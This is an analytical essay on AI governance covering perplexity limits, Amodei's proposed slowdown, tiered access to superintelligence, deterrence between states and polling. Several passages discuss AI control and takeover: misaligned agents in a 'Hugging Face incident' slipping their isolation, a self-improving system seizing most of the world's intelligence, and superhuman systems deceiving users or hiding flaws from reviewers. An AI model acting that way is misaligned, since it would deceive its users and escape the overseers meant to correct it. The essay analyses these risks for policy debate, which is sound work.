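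Of these, the failure to count gains from outside pretraining seems the most damaging. A limit on perplexity would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the score barely changed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws which assume progress comes from larger pretraining would fail if companies turned to reasoning instead. He cited growing evidence that larger pretraining might be bringing little further improvement. OpenAI's perplexity scores have since fallen sharply, which suggests that pretraining can still bring large gains, but his warning about the law still applies because companies can now improve their models in both ways. A company that had reached the perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to invest in methods the limit doesn't cover.

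The comparison problem is easier to solve. Companies divide text into tokens of different lengths, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes of text and its model scores 0.8, while another's average three bytes and its model scores 0.7, where lower is better. Converted to bits per byte, the scores are 0.29 for the first and 0.34 for the second, so the model with the worse original score is the better predictor. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting scores per byte for this reason. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft used the same tokens and test text as OpenAI.

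A shared test text would create another difficulty, because a developer could train on it, by accident or on purpose, and get a misleadingly low score. OpenAI measured its scores on its own private code, which its models had not seen in training. A developer trying to stay above a limit would instead want a high score, and might look for a test that made its model seem worse. An outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test text.

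Other objections concern the whole plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Pachocki did not specify the achievement, how to measure it or who would verify it. These gaps matter more than the choice of measure, because a developer that wanted to continue could declare almost any new monitoring tool to be the required successor.

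Microsoft's publication supports openness, but it does not commit the company to stopping at a limit. Anthropic had not published comparable scores by early December. Mowshowitz urged it to publish them, but noted that securities law might prevent this until 14 December because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

### Amodei's proposal to buy time

Amodei wants to slow progress mainly by changing how companies work, and his proposals do not depend on a single measurement. In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance: AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.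 The governments of those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

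Whether slowing down helps depends on how safeguards improve. If they improve with time spent on research, spreading one year's rise in ability over two years gives researchers twice as long to keep up. But if researchers need much stronger models to solve the important problems, slowing down at today's level achieves less. Amodei's own argument about 2023 supports the second possibility for older models, and he may be too confident that today's models are good enough for this research.

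Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules on the overall pace. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the speed limit might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and that they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The thresholds resemble Pachocki's limit. While measurements of how dangerous a model is remain poor, a fixed wait has the advantage of not depending on them.

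A wait of a given length slows progress more when new models follow one another quickly. If a company produced a new generation every 90 days and had to stop all work on the next one during the wait, a 60-day wait would lower its rate of progress by 40%, and a 90-day wait would halve it. In practice the effect would be smaller, since staff could continue working with older models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the same assumptions, that would lower its rate by about 13%.

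The only measure KTVU reports is a six-week delay in training. A CNN report carried by Scripps News says Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. That pause would restrict only outsiders, whereas the training delay also limits what the company itself has.

Many people who want a slowdown don't trust Amodei to run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition encourages the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay calling for restraint. Karpf thinks the essay is a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. He has some support from Mowshowitz, who reports that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic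 has since acted on the call by delaying its next model at some cost, but it chose that delay itself and can also end it.

Mowshowitz objects instead that Amodei assumes, without argument, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence. A Council on Foreign Relations article similarly argues that Anthropic has understated how hard it will be to control AI that improves itself. If they are right, no realistic delay would reduce the share of failures enough, and a slower approach would only postpone the same decision.

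Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep advanced chips from China while seeking a safety agreement with it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Restricting chips might lengthen the lead that allows a slowdown, but it could also make agreement harder to reach. Both his plan and Pachocki's would fail if a developer outside the agreement published the weights of an equally strong model, because attackers could then use that model to avoid everyone else's safeguards.

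Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's September essay, suggested a much weaker restraint. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would be the easiest plan to carry out, because each company could do it alone without giving up any progress. It would reduce misuse by outsiders but not the dangers of internal use.

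## Who should have access to a superhuman system?

If companies withhold a model from the public, as Musk suggested, people can't use it, but they could still share in what it produces and have a say in what it is for. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists separate questions about how to govern such systems, how to distribute their benefits fairly, and how to share access fairly.

Suppose a government runs a superhuman system and gives everyone the medicines it designs, but lets no private citizen use it. If citizens elect the people who set the system's goals, they also have something like a vote on those goals. If a company instead sells subscriptions to everyone, subscribers can use the system but have no vote on its limits, and someone who loses a job to it may see little benefit.

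The question of who should have access has five main answers. Most of their supporters have superintelligence in mind, not a system that is superhuman only at chess or mathematics.

### Everyone

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman proposed that developers first solve alignment, so that AI reliably pursues what people collectively want in the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He expects society to make mistakes and adapt quickly, and he wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society decides. Under this plan, the public could wait a long time for access if alignment proves difficult.

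Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks wide access would itself keep people safe. His July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, promised a personal superintelligence for everyone but said the company would have to be careful about what it made open source. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he argues more fully that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he argues, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to secure their systems. He concludes that the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

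The lawyer example works because a court hears both sides before anyone loses anything. The argument is weaker in computer security, where an attacker may exploit a flaw before it is repaired. In biology it mostly fails, because a superintelligent assistant can't do much for someone who has already caught an engineered virus. Zuckerberg says biology calls for extra humility because there is so little history to go on. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for harmful examples is a sensible way to handle fraud, but the first one in biology could be a pandemic.

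Giving everyone a superintelligence also wouldn't make people equally powerful. Meta would offer free versions and auction extra computing power. In a dispute with a tenant, a property company could then buy far more computing power for its AI lawyer. One participant in an online discussion, *Altman blog on post-AGI world*, asks what would stop a much stronger AI from taking, perhaps legally, the resources of someone with only a cheap, friendly one.

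Zuckerberg himself describes the most serious version of this problem. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. If it ran on a share *f* of the world's computing power and everyone else's AI stayed as it was, its share of the total intelligence would be

100*f* / (100*f* + 1 − *f*)

A self-improving system with 1% of the computing power would have just over half of the intelligence, and with 10% it would have about 92%. Zuckerberg proposes that companies reserve a significant majority of their computing power for people's own goals, but on these figures even reserving 90% would leave people with only about 8% of the intelligence. His proposal could still work if developers quickly passed each improvement on to everyone's personal AI. He also considers whether several self-improving systems would keep one another in check,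 but doubts that people could rely on systems they do not direct.

He is less convincing on alignment. He reasons that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals, because people won't adopt agents they can't trust. Social media feeds, which Altman discusses in his essay, are a good counterexample. They are enormously popular, even though Altman calls them misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling at the expense of what those people want in the long run.

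OpenAI's promise of access has since become more cautious. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) still wanted to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which may be less than the superintelligence Altman had written about a year earlier. They also wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote for OpenAI that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Altman then endorsed Pachocki's November proposal for common limits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. These proposals concern the pace of development, so they may delay universal access, but OpenAI has not abandoned that goal.

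Zuckerberg, by contrast, said in August 2026 that Meta would soon resume releasing some open-source models, and that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness could be good at first and harmful later, even without misuse. He thought sharing code and research would mostly benefit society in the short run, but could leave several developers nearly tied when very advanced AI was close. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but one with a two-week lead can't, so whoever skips the safety checks may win. Openness about safety methods does not have this drawback.

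Zuckerberg wants several frontier companies to keep one another in check, and he describes even a two-month advantage as incredibly valuable. A close race would make it harder for one company to dominate, but Bostrom expected safety to suffer in such a race.

### Everyone, but only through limited products

Some people who spoke to Mills would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell the public narrower products built on them.

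Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, turn this kind of compromise into a general scheme. They want access to become narrower and more closely supervised as a system becomes more capable, with three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Open or restricted |
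| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not available to download |

An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, how much damage it could do in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and proven safety. The highest of the four ratings would determine its tier. A fairly weak model that controls a power station would belong in Tier 3. So would any system that its developer offers for autonomous operation, including many of the agents sold today.

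The scheme is much stricter than current practice. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are at the frontier, so ordinary subscribers would lose access to them unless they belonged to a vetted organisation. That seems excessive for models whose developers already block the most dangerous requests, but someone could accept the principle of tiers and set the boundaries at higher levels of capability.

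For superintelligence, the most important part of Toh and Jain's scheme is its limit on capability. They hold that permitted access should narrow to zero as capability approaches this limit, and that nobody should build or deploy a system beyond it. The limit comes from a companion report, which defines it as the point at which people can no longer keep effective control. Toh and Jain do not say how to find that point before someone has passed it, which is the hardest part of the problem.

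They would have independent evaluation bodies assign the tiers, using criteria published by an international standards organisation. They admit that restrictions concentrate ability in fewer hands, that model weights leak, and that some developers will publish their models anyway.

Limited products are a good solution when people can check the hidden system's output. Doctors can test a new drug in trials, and a computer can check a formal proof. Nobody can test a 30-year economic plan that way, and a superhuman system might hide a flaw in software so well that no reviewer finds it. The owner might also offer a superhuman lawyer to property companies but not to tenants.

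### A few states, or an international body

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry mainly about one state getting superintelligence alone. They suggest that such a state might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If it lost control of the system, every other country would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project whether they expect the state to keep control of the system or lose it.

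Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or even bomb its data centres. The researchers believe the great powers are already close to this position. Under their strategy, several powers could have very strong AI, but none could have a monopoly. Governments would also use the controls that Toner criticised to try to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and small pariah states.

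Deterrence of this kind requires states to see what their rivals are doing. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like one that will produce the next chatbot. A state might therefore attack too late for deterrence to work, or attack too early and start a war over an ordinary product. To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear warnings before each step of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

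The history they cite gives mixed support. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. This shows that people consider such attacks when a rival is about to gain a terrible weapon. But the attacks never happened, and both countries built the bomb, so a government might doubt that its rivals would act.

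A balance between states also gives citizens no protection from their own government. A state too weak to dominate its rivals could still use superhuman AI to watch all of its own citizens.

Supporters of an international body hope to avoid relying on threats. The inspecting agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023 was one way to coordinate the leading developers. It also suggested that major governments merge their efforts into one project, or that everyone agree to limit how much AI improves each year. In June 2026 OpenAI called again for international oversight, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

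An inspecting agency would let companies and states keep their systems, within agreed limits. A joint project would hold the strongest system itself, so whoever controlled the project could have the monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. For that reason, the project's voting rules would matter more than its technology. OpenAI said in 2023 that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI, but admitted that it did not know how to design such a process.

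Either body would also have to find any developer working outside the agreement. OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy would be enough, but it argued in the same document that superintelligence would be hard to stop because it gets cheaper to build each year and more groups are trying to build it. Those trends would also make inspection harder.

### Nobody, until it can be shown to be safe

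The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is the shortest of the five proposals. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

The statement had more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000, including those of five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right. The number of signatures partly reflects how well the institute ran its campaign. The range of signatories is better evidence that the concern extends beyond one profession or party, though it doesn't show what most scientists think.

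The best argument for a ban is that governments can lift it later, while nobody may be able to undo the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence. People would also keep most of what AI already offers. The Future of Life Institute argued in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that ordinary AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems. A ban would give up whatever only superintelligence could provide, which might include cures for people who will die waiting.

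The second condition would let the public reject a system even if every scientist agreed that it was safe.

Both conditions are vague. The statement doesn't say how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether the public means the citizens of one country or of every country. The first condition might also be impossible to meet under the ban, because scientists may need to study something close to a superintelligence before they can agree that one is safe. Supporters could answer that researchers should test methods of control on weaker systems and stop when those methods begin to fail. These tests would provide useful evidence, but they wouldn't prove that the methods would work on a much more capable system.

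In 2023, before the statement was written, OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but enforcement would be difficult. Governments could find very large data centres fairly easily, but small ones would be much harder to find.

A developer could also legally build a system that surpassed everyone at hacking, biology and persuasion but was poor at other mental work, because it would not count as a superintelligence. The statement leaves open who should have access once the ban ends, so its supporters might then disagree about everything else in this debate.

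### What people tell pollsters

Surveys give some idea of whether the public supports developing superintelligence now. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, taken shortly before the institute launched its statement. In the institute's summary, 64% felt that superhuman AI "should not be developed until it is proven" safe, and only 5% supported what the institute called the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

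The wording probably affected that 5%. "Fast, unregulated development" sounds reckless, and a pollster who described the same situation as letting companies innovate under existing laws might have found more support.

In a longer report on the survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, while just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both. Someone could want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the overlap makes it hard to tell which policy people would prefer over the other. Most respondents also expected developers to build superhuman AI anyway.

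PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% of the 1,118 American voters in an older YouGov poll wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Almost the same share in the institute's survey wanted to wait until it is safe, which is a much weaker demand. Many respondents may have been expressing general unease rather than choosing between policies.

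Sampling error would be only two or three percentage points in surveys of this size, so the wording of the questions is a bigger source of doubt. These headline results also concern whether anyone should build superhuman AI, not who should be allowed to use it. Someone who would prefer a ban might still want everyone to have access if the ban failed. A survey about access could ask people to suppose a company has already built such a system, then ask them to choose between public access, access for approved users only, government control and switching it off.

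### Is a threshold of intelligence the wrong test?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea of superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. According to the summary in *ai is not normal technology*, they expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. They mainly advise governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can withstand and recover from AI failures. In a set of slides, Narayanan adds that policymakers should promote diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use.

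On this view, an official should ask what a system can do in the world and who can stop it, rather than how intelligent it is. A brilliant chemistry model that can't order materials may be less dangerous than a mediocre model that controls the gates of a dam. This is a useful correction to any policy that takes effect only at a single threshold. Resilience is also worth having under every other answer, because hospitals need backup systems no matter who owns the AI.

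The position assumes that people can control very capable systems without a technical breakthrough. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that some of the policies may be right but that this assumption is deeply wrong.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports the critic. OpenAI's staff had full authority over the agents and received an alarm, yet let the test continue. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation and a quicker response would have stopped those agents, and they would probably be right. That reply would be less reassuring if the system were better than OpenAI's engineers at finding gaps in the isolation.

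People may also give up control voluntarily. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who always accepted the system's advice would still formally be in charge, but the company would do whatever the system recommended.

### Access to something nobody can check

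Users can often judge the work of today's AI by reading the letter it wrote or running the program. Using a superhuman system would be more like hiring an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The client would have to trust the expert's ability and loyalty.

Many people want a second opinion in such cases. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than a human. Of those surveyed, 81% chose a combination of the two, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone.

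Whether the human helps depends on what happens when the human and the AI disagree. Suppose an AI gives the right yes-or-no answer on 98% of scans and a doctor on 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 11.6% of scans, and the AI will be right in about 84% of those disagreements. A doctor who always overrules the AI therefore reduces accuracy to 90%, and one who always defers to it leaves accuracy at 98%.

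The doctor becomes very useful if a further test settles each disagreement. Then the only mistakes left are those the AI and the doctor both make, which is 0.2% of scans instead of the AI's 2%. People can usefully check a system that is better than they are, provided there is an independent way to find out who was right. There may be no such test for advice on a treaty or a lifetime's investments until it is too late to change course.

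Loyalty is even harder to check than accuracy. Meta wants personal agents to share their user's goals, not the company's, and promises a private mode that even Meta can't see into. This would protect people from the company, but it would also prevent the company from noticing an agent that was deceiving its user or helping to plan an attack. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power" when one of the world's largest platforms supplies the agent. A user could ask a rival company's AI to check the first one, but the two may share faults if their developers trained them in similar ways.

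Being able to use a system is therefore worth less when users can't tell whose interests it serves. A share of the benefits is easier to judge, since people can usually tell whether they are healthier or better off. A vote could give them some of the protection they can't get on their own, because governments can pay for inspectors, demand test records and order a company to switch a system off.

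Zuckerberg argues that people have different values, so each should direct their own superintelligence rather than have one set of aims chosen for everybody. That is a good reason to let people choose how to use AI in their own lives, but the argument fails for choices that affect everyone, such as whether anybody may run an agent that can copy itself. Meta has given its board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release meets them, which is better than leaving the decision to Zuckerberg alone. But he still controls the company, and the billions of people he hopes will use its agents do not elect the board.
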